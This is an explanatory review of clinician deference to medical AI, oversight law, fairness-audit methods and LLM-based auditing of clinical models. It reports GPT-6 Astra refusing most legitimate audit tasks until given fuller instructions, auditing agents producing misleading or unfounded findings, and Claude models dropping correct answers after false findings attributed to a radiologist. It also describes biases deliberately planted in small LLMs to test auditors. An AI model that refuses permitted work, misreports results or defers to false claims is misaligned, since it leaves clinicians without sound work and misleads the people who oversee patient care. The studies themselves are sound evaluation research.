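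When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of participants acting as jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bettelheim reports that telling jurors the error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. A hospital that measures its software's error rates could therefore help its doctors in court as well as in the clinic.

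Bernstein and colleagues tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI's result affects a radiologist's liability. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk* (2026), 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 75% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 53% when he had read it first without AI and then again with it.

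The extra reading protected the radiologist without helping the patient, since he was wrong both times and the patient suffered the same injury. Hospitals might adopt the practice for legal reasons without knowing whether it improves diagnosis. It may still be worth the extra time if it makes radiologists more willing to overrule wrong advice. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, one of the researchers said that existing biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI.

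Mock jurors are only a rough guide to real trials, because they read a short summary, heard no expert witnesses and did not debate the case with other jurors. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The effect of such laws on deference would depend on their wording. Protecting doctors who overrule the AI for good reasons would make independent judgement less risky, but protecting those who follow wrong advice would remove one reason to check it. The second effect might be small, because full responsibility made no difference in the Chinese trial.

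### What the EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

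None of these duties applies yet. For AI built into medical devices, they start in August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some that control access to essential services. A hospital may therefore have to meet the duties for some of its software eight months before the rest.

No remedy in these trials would satisfy Article 14 on its own, because none covers every ability the article lists. The warnings about how often the model errs and which recommendations deserve suspicion come closest to meeting the part about automation bias. But Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of that bias, and sets no limit on how often clinicians may accept wrong output. A provider might argue that a notice in the manual is enough, even if it doesn't change what clinicians do.

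Withholding predictions could create a problem under the same article, because clinicians who take a missing score to mean that the patient is healthy are misinterpreting the system's output. Providers have notice of that risk from the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, so a careful provider would test how clinicians understand the message before selling the software. The hospital largely decides the order of work and the division of responsibility, although a provider can build either into the screen.

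The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software explains which software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, not how hospitals should supervise their staff. (US anti-discrimination rules impose separate duties.) The relevant condition for exemption is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance describes the FDA's interpretation of the law and is not itself binding.

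A traffic light would not meet the FDA's condition, because it shows the physician how confident three other models are but not why. Hiding a prediction gives her nothing to review. Answering first makes her less dependent on the software but doesn't show her the basis for its answer. Reasons and cited sources are much closer to what the FDA asks for, but physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues still abandoned correct answers when shown cited passages. Software could therefore meet the condition and still lead many physicians into error.

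Both sets of rules concern what a clinician is able to do, such as review the evidence or reject the output. The trials measured what clinicians did, which was often to accept a wrong answer even with the evidence in front of them. Regulators could close part of this gap by asking providers to test typical users with planted errors, at a rate close to the software's own error rate. Providers would report how many wrong outputs the users rejected and how many correct ones they rejected by mistake. For accurate software, the test would need many cases and so be expensive, but it would show whether human oversight of that product worked.

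## How a fairness audit of a clinical model works

To audit a model for fairness, a hospital runs it on many patients whose outcomes are already known, then compares the model's errors across groups.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for auditing medical AI for unfairness and other kinds of failure. Auditors define what the model is for, map how it could fail, collect the data and documents they need, test the model, decide how to respond, and then plan a repeat audit. A hospital can do most of this without the model's code if it can submit new cases and see the outputs.

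### The task and the harm of each error

Auditors start by finding out who uses the output, what they do with it, and what happens to the patient when it is wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, auditors of software that looks for hip fractures on X-rays scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency, to decide which to investigate first. A failure that could injure or kill someone scored 4 for severity, and one that happened several times a day scored 4 for frequency. The framework also allows a score for how easily staff would detect the failure, but the auditors left it out because most of the failures would have been hard to detect in the existing workflow.

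The comparison between groups that matters most depends on the harm the model's errors can cause. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) give three examples in *KAISEN*, a software pipeline for fairness audits that they tested on synthetic patients. A missed case of sepsis delays antibiotics, so auditors should compare how often the model misses sepsis in each group. They should do this at a fixed rate of alarms, since nurses who get too many alarms stop responding to them. When a model predicts readmission, a miss can also do more harm than a false alarm, because a miss sends a sick patient home without support, while a false alarm wastes a nurse's visit. When a model predicts death in hospital, doctors may use the percentage itself in discussing treatment with the family, so it matters most that 30% of patients with a predicted 30% risk die in every group.

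### Choosing the subgroups

A fairness audit usually starts with age, sex and ethnicity because most datasets record them. KAISEN covers 15 traits, including insurance, income and housing. Liu and colleagues also recommend subgroups specific to the task, which require clinical knowledge to identify.

One model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. It did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. A breakdown by age, sex and ethnicity could easily have missed this. Someone had to suspect that chest drains mattered and identify the X-rays that showed them.

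Auditors can also find subgroups by reading the model's errors. The hip-fracture auditors noticed that many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints. They labelled every such hip in the data and found the model was wrong in 50% of them, compared with 2.5% of all cases.

### Four definitions of fairness

In the formulas below, Y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the patient, S is the model's risk score, and A is the patient's group. P(X | Z) means the probability of X among patients for whom Z is true. Each formula must hold for any two groups a and b.

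- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). The model flags the same share of sick patients in each group, so its sensitivity is equal.
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity, plus P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). The model also flags the same share of healthy patients in each group, so its false-positive rate is equal.
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b). A flagged patient is equally likely to be sick in each group.
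- Calibration by group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a. Of the patients in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% have the condition.

To check calibration, auditors usually sort patients into bands of predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each band with the share of its patients who were actually sick. Averaging over the bands can hide a large error in one of them. In KAISEN's synthetic data, predictions were off by about 7 percentage points on average but by 34 points in the worst band.

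A model usually can't satisfy all four definitions at once. Suppose it gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 10%, both figures are exactly right in both groups, and it flags everyone with a risk of 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scored 60% and flagged | 400, of whom 240 are sick | 100, of whom 60 are sick |
| Scored 10% and not flagged | 600, of whom 60 are sick | 900, of whom 90 are sick |
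| Flagged patients who are sick | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (240 of 300) | 40% (60 of 150) |
| False-positive rate | 23% (160 of 700) | 5% (40 of 850) |

The model is perfectly calibrated and satisfies predictive parity, yet it misses 60% of the sick patients in Group B and only 20% of those in Group A. To catch the 90 sick patients it misses in Group B, the hospital would have to flag 900 more people, 810 of whom are healthy.

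This is not a peculiarity of the chosen numbers. If p is the share of a group that has the condition, and PPV is the share of flagged patients who have it, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

When a disease is more common in one group than another, a model with the same PPV and sensitivity in both groups must have different false-positive rates. It therefore can't satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds, except in extreme cases such as a model that never gives a false alarm. Someone has to decide which definition matters more for the task, because the answer can't be calculated from the data.

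### Gaps in small groups

Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.80 in a large group and 0.65 in a smaller group with 100 cases. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity s measured on n cases is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

For the smaller group, this gives an interval of 0.56 to 0.74. The interval excludes 0.80, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of patients who have the disease. If 5% of the group has it, the auditors need about 2,000 patients to find 100 cases.

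Suppose the auditors then split the smaller group into four by age and sex, with 25 cases in each part. Each confidence interval is now roughly twice as wide. If the sensitivity is still 0.65 in each part, the interval is 0.46 to 0.84, which includes 0.80. The model performs no better for these patients than before, but none of the four results is clear evidence of a problem.

Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If the model performs equally well in 40 subgroups and the auditors test each at the 5% level, they should expect about two false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The auditors could correct for this by dividing the 5% by 40, but the interval for the 100-case group would then stretch from about 0.50 to 0.80, just wide enough to make a real gap inconclusive. KAISEN uses a less strict correction, which limits the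 expected share of false alarms among the gaps it reports.

Software that ranks subgroups by the size of the gap tends to put the smallest ones at the top, because a few unusual patients can change their results a lot. *FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2020), an earlier auditing tool, sorted patients at a Boston hospital into 432 overlapping groups by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance. The group with the largest disparity was 16 Black men aged 15 to 25 on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The model had predicted mood disorders too often in this group and schizophrenia too rarely. That pattern could be dangerous, but 16 patients are too few to tell. Liu and colleagues therefore use subgroup results to find possible problems, which auditors should then confirm in a larger sample.

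An audit that finds no significant gap may have had too few cases to detect one. In KAISEN's synthetic data, the largest gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had about 30 cases, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside each result, so that readers can tell "no gap" from "not enough data".

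To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity between groups of 0.80 versus 0.75, auditors need about 1,100 patients with the disease in each group. If 5% of patients have the disease, that means about 22,000 patients per group. Few hospitals will have enough patients when the disease is uncommon and the group is a small minority.

### When the target is wrong

All four definitions depend on Y, the outcome in the data. If Y is a poor measure of what the hospital cares about, a model can pass every test and still be unfair. Kusner and Loftus (2020) make this point about equal opportunity in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, using the example of a bank that lends to people who have repaid earlier loans. Employer discrimination can make it harder for a disabled person to repay, and comparing only people who did repay won't reveal that.

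In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found such a flaw in a score that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the score predicted the cost of each patient's care. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients have less access to care.

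Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. Around that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

Some routine comparisons would have reassured an auditor. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients. Black patients were about 12% of the sample but 18% of those in the programme, so an auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the score slightly favoured them. Comparing predicted with actual costs could also have shown no problem, because the score predicted cost. But Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients on average, and their care cost only 12%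 more.

The researchers found the bias when they compared the scores with a different outcome, the patients' health. They calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from about 18% to 46.5%. To find such a flaw, someone has to question whether spending is a good measure of need, and then obtain health data that the model's developers did not use as the target.

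### Causes and remedies

Once auditors have confirmed a gap, they need to know why it exists, because retraining a model won't help much if the records are wrong. KAISEN's diagnostic alters the features suspected of standing in for group membership and measures how much the predictions change. It also checks whether predictions and recorded outcomes disagree unusually often in the affected group, which could mean the records are wrong.

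When given the right features, the diagnostic identified the cause correctly in all 144 simulations that had at most one problem. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan then gave it unrelated features in 48 simulations where the model was at fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to the records in the other 12. Nothing in the output indicated an error. Auditors therefore need to justify their choice of features before the test. Clinicians can help with this because they may know, for example, that missed appointments often reflect a lack of transport.

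Liu and colleagues list several responses to a confirmed problem. The developer can retrain the model on more varied data, change the threshold at which it flags patients, or narrow its intended use. The hospital can add human oversight, stop using the model for certain patients, or withdraw it.

Extra oversight is probably the easiest of these to arrange, but experiments on automation bias suggest it may not be enough. Clinicians who saw predictions from a biased model were 11 points less accurate than they had been without AI. A specific warning is more promising than a general request for vigilance. A radiologist who knows that the hip-fracture software is wrong half the time on abnormal bones can see the abnormality and disregard the output. A warning that a sepsis score is less reliable for patients on Medicaid is much less useful, because the clinician still can't tell which scores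 are wrong.

Excluding a group from the model protects those patients from its errors, but it also denies them any benefit. Liu and colleagues warn that this could legitimise a two-tier health service.

Adjusting the model for one definition of fairness may not help with another. In 48 simulated runs, KAISEN recalibrated the scores separately for each insurance group. Calibration improved in 33 runs, but the equalised-odds gap (the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate) narrowed in only 19. When KAISEN also set a separate threshold for each group, the gap narrowed in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 percentage points to 22. Separate thresholds would require the hospital to know each patient's insurance status when the model ran and to treat two patients with the same score differently because of it, which is a legal and ethical decision as much as a technical one.

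### After deployment

A model that passes an audit can become unfair later, for instance if a hospital starts serving a different population. The KAISEN monitor therefore recalculates the equalised-odds gap for each batch of 1,200 patients and raises an alarm when the gap has grown enough. In 48 simulated runs, the model began to miss more sick patients who had Medicaid or no insurance. At a middle setting, the monitor detected the change in 40 runs, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients. It also raised 27 false alarms.

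All of the false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. So an alarm level that works well in one hospital may work badly in another. A cautious hospital would set the level using its own data, after deciding how many false alarms its staff can investigate and how long it can tolerate an undetected problem.

Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals also agree in advance on a minimum level of performance, and immediately stop using the model if it falls below that level. This avoids an argument about whether a disappointing result is bad enough to stop using the model when staff may already depend on it.

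### A duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to tools that support decisions about patient care. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the rule covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software.

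Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those traits as an input, and to reduce the risk that the tools discriminate. The rule does not prescribe a statistical audit or a measure of fairness. Checking a tool's inputs can also miss some kinds of bias, such as the flaw in the cost-based score, which came from the outcome it predicted.

The duty took effect on May 1, 2025, and was still in force in June 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The section on decision tools was not affected, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions still apply. It is less certain whether the government will enforce them. Shortly before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology pointed to changed priorities, a reorganised department and the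 removal of online guidance.

### The case for automation

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 74% had checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had checked all or most. Most respondents from the other 26% did not know whether their hospital had checked any. Healthcare Dive reported 44% from 2023 data, which matches the share that had checked all or most of their models that year.

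The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those surveyed replied. The figures also don't measure the quality of the checks. A hospital that compared two averages and one that followed every step above could both have answered yes. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check their models, although some of them may serve patients missing from a developer's data.

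The work is also repetitive. A hospital that compares 10 subgroups for each of its 30 models every quarter makes 1,200 comparisons a year. *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "expertise bottleneck", in which hospitals adopt models faster than their few qualified reviewers can assess them. A manual review can take months, during which the model may continue to affect patients.

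Software such as KAISEN can already calculate the gaps, run the tests, correct for multiple comparisons and do the monitoring. LLMs now attempt some of the steps that require judgement. Ionescu and colleagues had LLM agents read research on colorectal cancer in younger adults, then propose which traits to examine and which fairness measures to use. The researchers used software to score how close the proposals were in meaning to experts' statements, which does not directly test whether the proposals were right.

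*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes *ModelAuditor*, an LLM agent that audits models that read medical images. The agent asks the user where the hospital will use the model, and then two copies of the LLM debate which measures and conditions to test. The software alters a sample of images to mimic those conditions, for example by changing the brightness, and measures how much the model's performance drops. The agent then writes a report with suggested remedies. An audit takes less than 10 minutes of computing on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

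The agent's choice of measures matched an expert guideline in all three of the researchers' main tests, though its instructions were based on the same guideline. The agent mainly tests whether a model still works with new equipment and in new surroundings, not whether it makes more errors for some groups of patients. Changing a photograph's brightness also can't add the patients missing from a dataset.

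Someone with clinical knowledge still has to confirm that the model predicts the right thing, judge which errors do the most harm, suggest subgroups that no database lists, and decide how large a gap is tolerable. The audit report also needs checking. In one audit, *ModelAuditor* found that a melanoma classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.47 after a modest change in brightness. The plain-language summary said the model "would miss every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting, but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss more than half.

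## Tests of automated auditors against known answers

*ModelAuditor*'s misleading sentence about melanomas was easy to catch because the audit's own figures contradicted it. An overlooked flaw produces no such contradiction. To measure how often auditors miss flaws, researchers have planted flaws in models and counted how many the auditor finds, much as they plant wrong labels to test clinicians.

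### Flaws planted in stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries during the 1990s. The models ranged from a standard statistical formula to a neural network. Four predicted death within six months, and four predicted death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model, put one flaw in each copy, and mixed the 24 flawed copies with the 8 clean models.

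They defined the flaws in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Taking 1 off the log-odds divides the odds by about 2.7, which turns a 50% risk of death into 27% and a 20% risk into 8%. There were three kinds of flaw:

- Under-prediction in a subgroup. The copy took 1 off the log-odds of patients who shared two or three traits, such as women who had lost half their field of vision.
- A reversed risk factor. If drowsiness added 1.1 to a patient's log-odds in the clean model, it subtracted 1.1 in the copy.
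- An implausible step. The log-odds jumped up or down by 1 above an arbitrary cut-off for age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. In one copy, the predicted risk of death dropped abruptly after age 78.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. It was not told which models had flaws and could not see inside any of them. It could only run calculations and get predictions for invented patients. Its instructions were to list any problems of these three kinds that a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected. They did not mention planted flaws, and they allowed an empty list. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, typically taking 16 minutes.

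| Planted flaw | Audits that found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-prediction in a subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 (96%) | 24 of 24 |

GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of its 69 successful audits. All three failures were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a disorder of spatial perception. This was the smallest reversal. The three audits of each model always agreed on whether the flaw was there, so repeating the audit would not have caught the flaw it missed. The result is therefore closer to 23 successes in 24 models than to 69 in 72 audits, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

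The script in the last column used no LLM. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, and gave it a list of ten established risk factors for a bad outcome after stroke. GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge and design its own search, so the comparison favours the script. But the prompt also specified what kinds of problem GPT-6 Astra should look for. The experiment therefore did not test the main reason to use an LLM instead of a script, which is that an LLM might detect a kind of flaw nobody anticipated.

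GPT-6 Astra also wrote a simplified formula for each model. The formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for formulas fitted by a conventional method. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, so a clinician could not check one by reading it.

### Why most of the reported problems failed the check

Across all 32 models, GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. Liu and Yang had decided in advance how a program would check each report against the model. A reported step or subgroup, for example, passed only if the model's log-odds shifted by at least 0.25, enough to move a 20% risk to about 24%. They expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 655 (60%) of the 1,089 that the program could check failed.

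| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real on average, but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Of the 412 small effects, 409 were steps, and these came from two types of model that sort patients by rules such as "older than 71", so their predictions rise and fall in small jumps. GPT-6 Astra described the jumps correctly but was poor at judging which measurements mattered. The median jump was 0.15, which would move a 20% risk to 22.5%, and one in eight was below 0.05. Few clinical reviewers would want jumps this small corrected.

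The 164 reports that the program could not find are more troubling. Some may be true only of an unusual patient that GPT-6 Astra invented, and others may not be true of any patient. Liu and Yang devised these categories after seeing the results, so the split between trivial and unfounded reports is less reliable than the overall failure rate.

Audits of clean models produced more reports than audits of flawed ones, averaging 17.3 per audit compared with 10.0. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of these audits, and the program found no sign of it in 11.

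This matters because most models a hospital audits will probably not have a flaw as large as the planted ones. Suppose 10 of 100 models have one. At the rates in this experiment, the top item on the list would be the serious flaw for about 9 of those 10 models, but about 79 of the other 90 models would also have a top item. If the hospital ran each top item through the program, the 9 serious flaws and about 22 of the other 79 items would pass. Its staff would then have about 31 items to consider instead of 88, and 9 of them would be serious flaws.

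Some of the 22 might also deserve attention, because "clean" means only that Liu and Yang planted nothing in the model. It could still have learned a real fault from the data. They suggest using an LLM to propose problems and a program to check each one before a person reads it. The check is easy to run because it needs only the model's predictions, not patients' outcomes.

Even an accurate description of a model may be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not on the list of established risk factors. Only 11% held in patients who had joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of traits. After Liu and Yang discarded relationships that failed a test on the earlier patients, 33% of the rest held. A conventional statistical search did about as well, at 30%. A hospital should not change its treatment of patients based on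 an audit's finding that a model has "discovered" a new risk factor.

These results come from one LLM and one much-studied dataset, which GPT-6 Astra may have seen in training. The flaws were also large. A model that understated a group's risk by 0.3 instead of 1 could still harm many patients, and the one missed flaw suggests that GPT-6 Astra would find errors of that size less reliably.

### What an audit by queries can miss

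GPT-6 Astra had no records of what happened to real patients, so it could not compare the models' sensitivity or calibration between groups, which is the core of a fairness audit. Instead, it looked for predictions that departed from what a patient's other traits implied. It could vary only the 25 traits that the models used as inputs, which included age and sex but not ethnicity, income or insurance. Tests on invented patients therefore could not reveal whether a model missed more deaths among poorer patients.

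However, queries can sometimes expose biased records. In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They trained a neural network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network underestimated these women's log-odds of death by 1.6, so a woman with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a 17% risk.

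GPT-6 Astra, using a calculation tool, identified the group almost exactly in all six audits. It raised one false alarm in six audits of a network trained on complete records. Seeing the network's weights, its internal numbers, made no measurable difference, so a hospital might be able to run this kind of audit without the vendor's cooperation.

The bias was detectable because it affected a particular combination of traits. If the records had understated deaths equally for all women, the network would have predicted a lower risk for women. An auditor would then have needed outside medical knowledge to tell a recording error from a real difference between the sexes.

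The results also depended heavily on the set-up. Without the calculation tool, and with only the instruction "Answer the user's request", GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. The refusals included the objection that a group's risk can't be called too low without a standard to compare it with. They stopped when a longer instruction told the model to choose a sensible standard and continue. Three other GPT-6 models, each tested once with the tool, did worse. Two found the group but put the age limit at 70, one missed the group, and two of the three raised a false alarm on the unbiased network.

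GPT-6 Astra was much less reliable at repairing the network. In one task, Liu and Yang asked it to raise the affected women's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. In all three attempts, it raised everyone's log-odds by 0.8. This kind of network can't produce a perfectly sharp change at age 65, and spreading the error evenly minimized the largest error. But this repair would have corrected only half of the bias and more than doubled the predicted odds of death for every other patient. When given a stated tolerance and the calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra came much closer to the requested change, though a simple script still did slightly better.

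### Biases planted in language models

Many clinical tools now return text rather than a risk score, and their biases may depend on how a case is worded. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in small LLMs that answer medical questions. Some learned to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, some to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others to choose low doses for Asian patients. Another LLM, told only that each model might be biased, audited 163 of them. It received ten sample answers from each model and could question that model for up to 15 turns.

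The auditor did best on the racial bias and worst on the age bias, probably because the models often revealed the racial bias in their written reasoning. They cited the patient's race in 79% of the answers affected by racial bias, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. Across the models, the auditor's success correlated closely with how often the reasoning mentioned the trait. Hospitals probably most need help finding the biases that a model never states.

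The auditor also stopped early, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns when it could only question the model. Extra tools did not always help. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more "honest", but the altered model mentioned lithium, a drug the patient in the case was not taking. The auditor then suspected a bias towards prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder and never tested the patient's age, which was the real trigger. All 163 models had a planted bias, so the experiment can't show how often the auditor would report a bias in an unbiased model.

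### Telling bias from noise

A more direct way to audit an LLM is to give it the same case twice, changing only the patient's race, sex or insurance, and see whether the recommended action changes. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it changes. But an LLM's output is normally partly random, so the recommendation may change even when the case is identical.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this background variation with software called FairMedAgent. They ran each of 16 invented cases through an LLM ten times, unchanged, and compared every pair of runs on six decisions. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the LLM had no criteria. Across six LLMs, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

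An auditor who ignores how much decisions vary when the same prompt is repeated can mistake noise for bias. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description changed 5 of 24. The researchers later found that they had worded one of the original prompts differently, so these counts are unreliable.

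The opposite mistake is easier to make. For a yes/no decision, the expected flip rate is

flip rate = background rate + d²

Here the background rate is how often two of the LLM's answers to the same description differ, averaged over the two descriptions, and d is the difference in the probability of the action. Suppose an LLM recommends admission 30% of the time under one description of a patient and 40% under another. Two answers differ in 42% of pairs under the first description (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) and 48% under the second, so the background rate is 45%. The difference of 10 percentage points in admissions raises the flip rate only to 46%, and an auditor could easily dismiss that increase as noise.

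Counting the flips in each direction solves much of this problem. In 1,000 such pairs, about 280 would change from no admission to admission under the second description, and 180 would change the other way. The difference of 100 is the 10-point gap. This count can still miss a bias that favours a group in some cases and harms it in others.

Auditors can reduce the noise by turning off random word choice, but they then risk auditing a different system from the one in use. Turning it off removed all variation in three of the four LLMs the researchers ran on their own computer, but not in one they used through an outside company. If a hospital's tool uses random word choice, an audit without it may exaggerate a small bias or hide it. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend using the same settings as the working system and reporting the background rate for each decision. They do not claim to have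 found bias in any of the LLMs.

### Choosing what to measure

To calculate a gap between groups, someone must first decide which groups to compare and which errors matter. Ionescu and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center split this work between two LLM agents in their study of colorectal cancer before age 50. The first agent summarised disparities in the disease, and the second based its recommendations on that summary. With retrieval, the first agent could look up passages from 39 articles, including 17 distractors that were not about disparities. The second could consult a library of fairness definitions.

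The scoring software compared each answer with the experts' statement by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A perfect match scores 1. The scores in the table are averages over 100 runs.

| LLM | Disparities, without retrieval | Disparities, with retrieval | Fairness measures, without retrieval | Fairness measures, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.754 | 0.802 | 0.596 | 0.686 |
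| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.761 | 0.814 | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.729 | 0.733 |

Retrieval consistently brought the summaries of disparities closer to the experts' statement. For the fairness measures, it clearly helped only the smallest LLM.

An agent can score higher without giving correct advice more often. According to the experts' statement, men with the disease have poorer survival than women. If an agent wrote "better" instead of "poorer", its summary would be wrong on a point that affects the audit, but most of its words would still match the statement. Retrieval might also raise the score just by making an agent's wording more like that of the medical literature.

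Another problem is that the experts' statement on fairness measures recommends both equal opportunity and equality of false-negative rates, along with equalised odds if feasible. The first two are the same requirement, because a model that catches 80% of sick patients in each group also misses 20% in each. An agent that named only one of them could score lower despite omitting nothing of substance. Counting how many of the necessary traits and measures each agent named, and how many unsuitable ones it added, would be more informative.

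The agents also never examined a prediction model. They recommended what an auditor should measure, but nobody took those measurements to see whether they would expose a real problem.

Kuhn and Buettner went further with *ModelAuditor*, testing the melanoma classifier it had audited on photographs from other sources. The classifier's AUC fell by more than 15%, consistent with the agent's warnings. But the new photographs differed in lighting, framing and background, so the fall does not show which warning was right. Retraining other imaging models following the agent's recommendations recovered 15–25% of the performance they had lost in new settings, more than a generic method did. The advice was evidently useful, but without a list of known flaws, researchers cannot count how many the agent missed.

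Once people have chosen the groups and the measure, software can efficiently estimate the gap between groups. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed a method that repeatedly selects the cases likely to reduce uncertainty the most. They tested it on a classifier of hateful comments that they had deliberately made less accurate for some groups. The method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap in AUC to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. However, it assumes that the auditor already has a large set of cases with known answers. In medicine, patients with known outcomes are often scarcer than queries, so the method would not solve the problem of small groups.

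### Whether an AI reviewer defers

An AI system that replaces a human reviewer doesn't get tired or worry about lawsuits, but it can still give up a correct answer. In an August 2026 pilot, Roy and colleagues asked four Claude models yes/no questions about medical images. After a model had answered from the image alone, it received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool the model could choose to use or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

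Claude Opus 5, which the developer ranks as the strongest of the four, abandoned 10 of 13 correct answers when the finding was attributed to a radiologist, but only 1 of 13 when it was attributed to the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked the weakest, abandoned 16 of 18 for the radiologist and 15 of 18 for the tool. Clinicians make the same kind of commission error. Unlike Opus 5, however, the doctors in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice about equally whether they thought it came from a radiologist or an AI.

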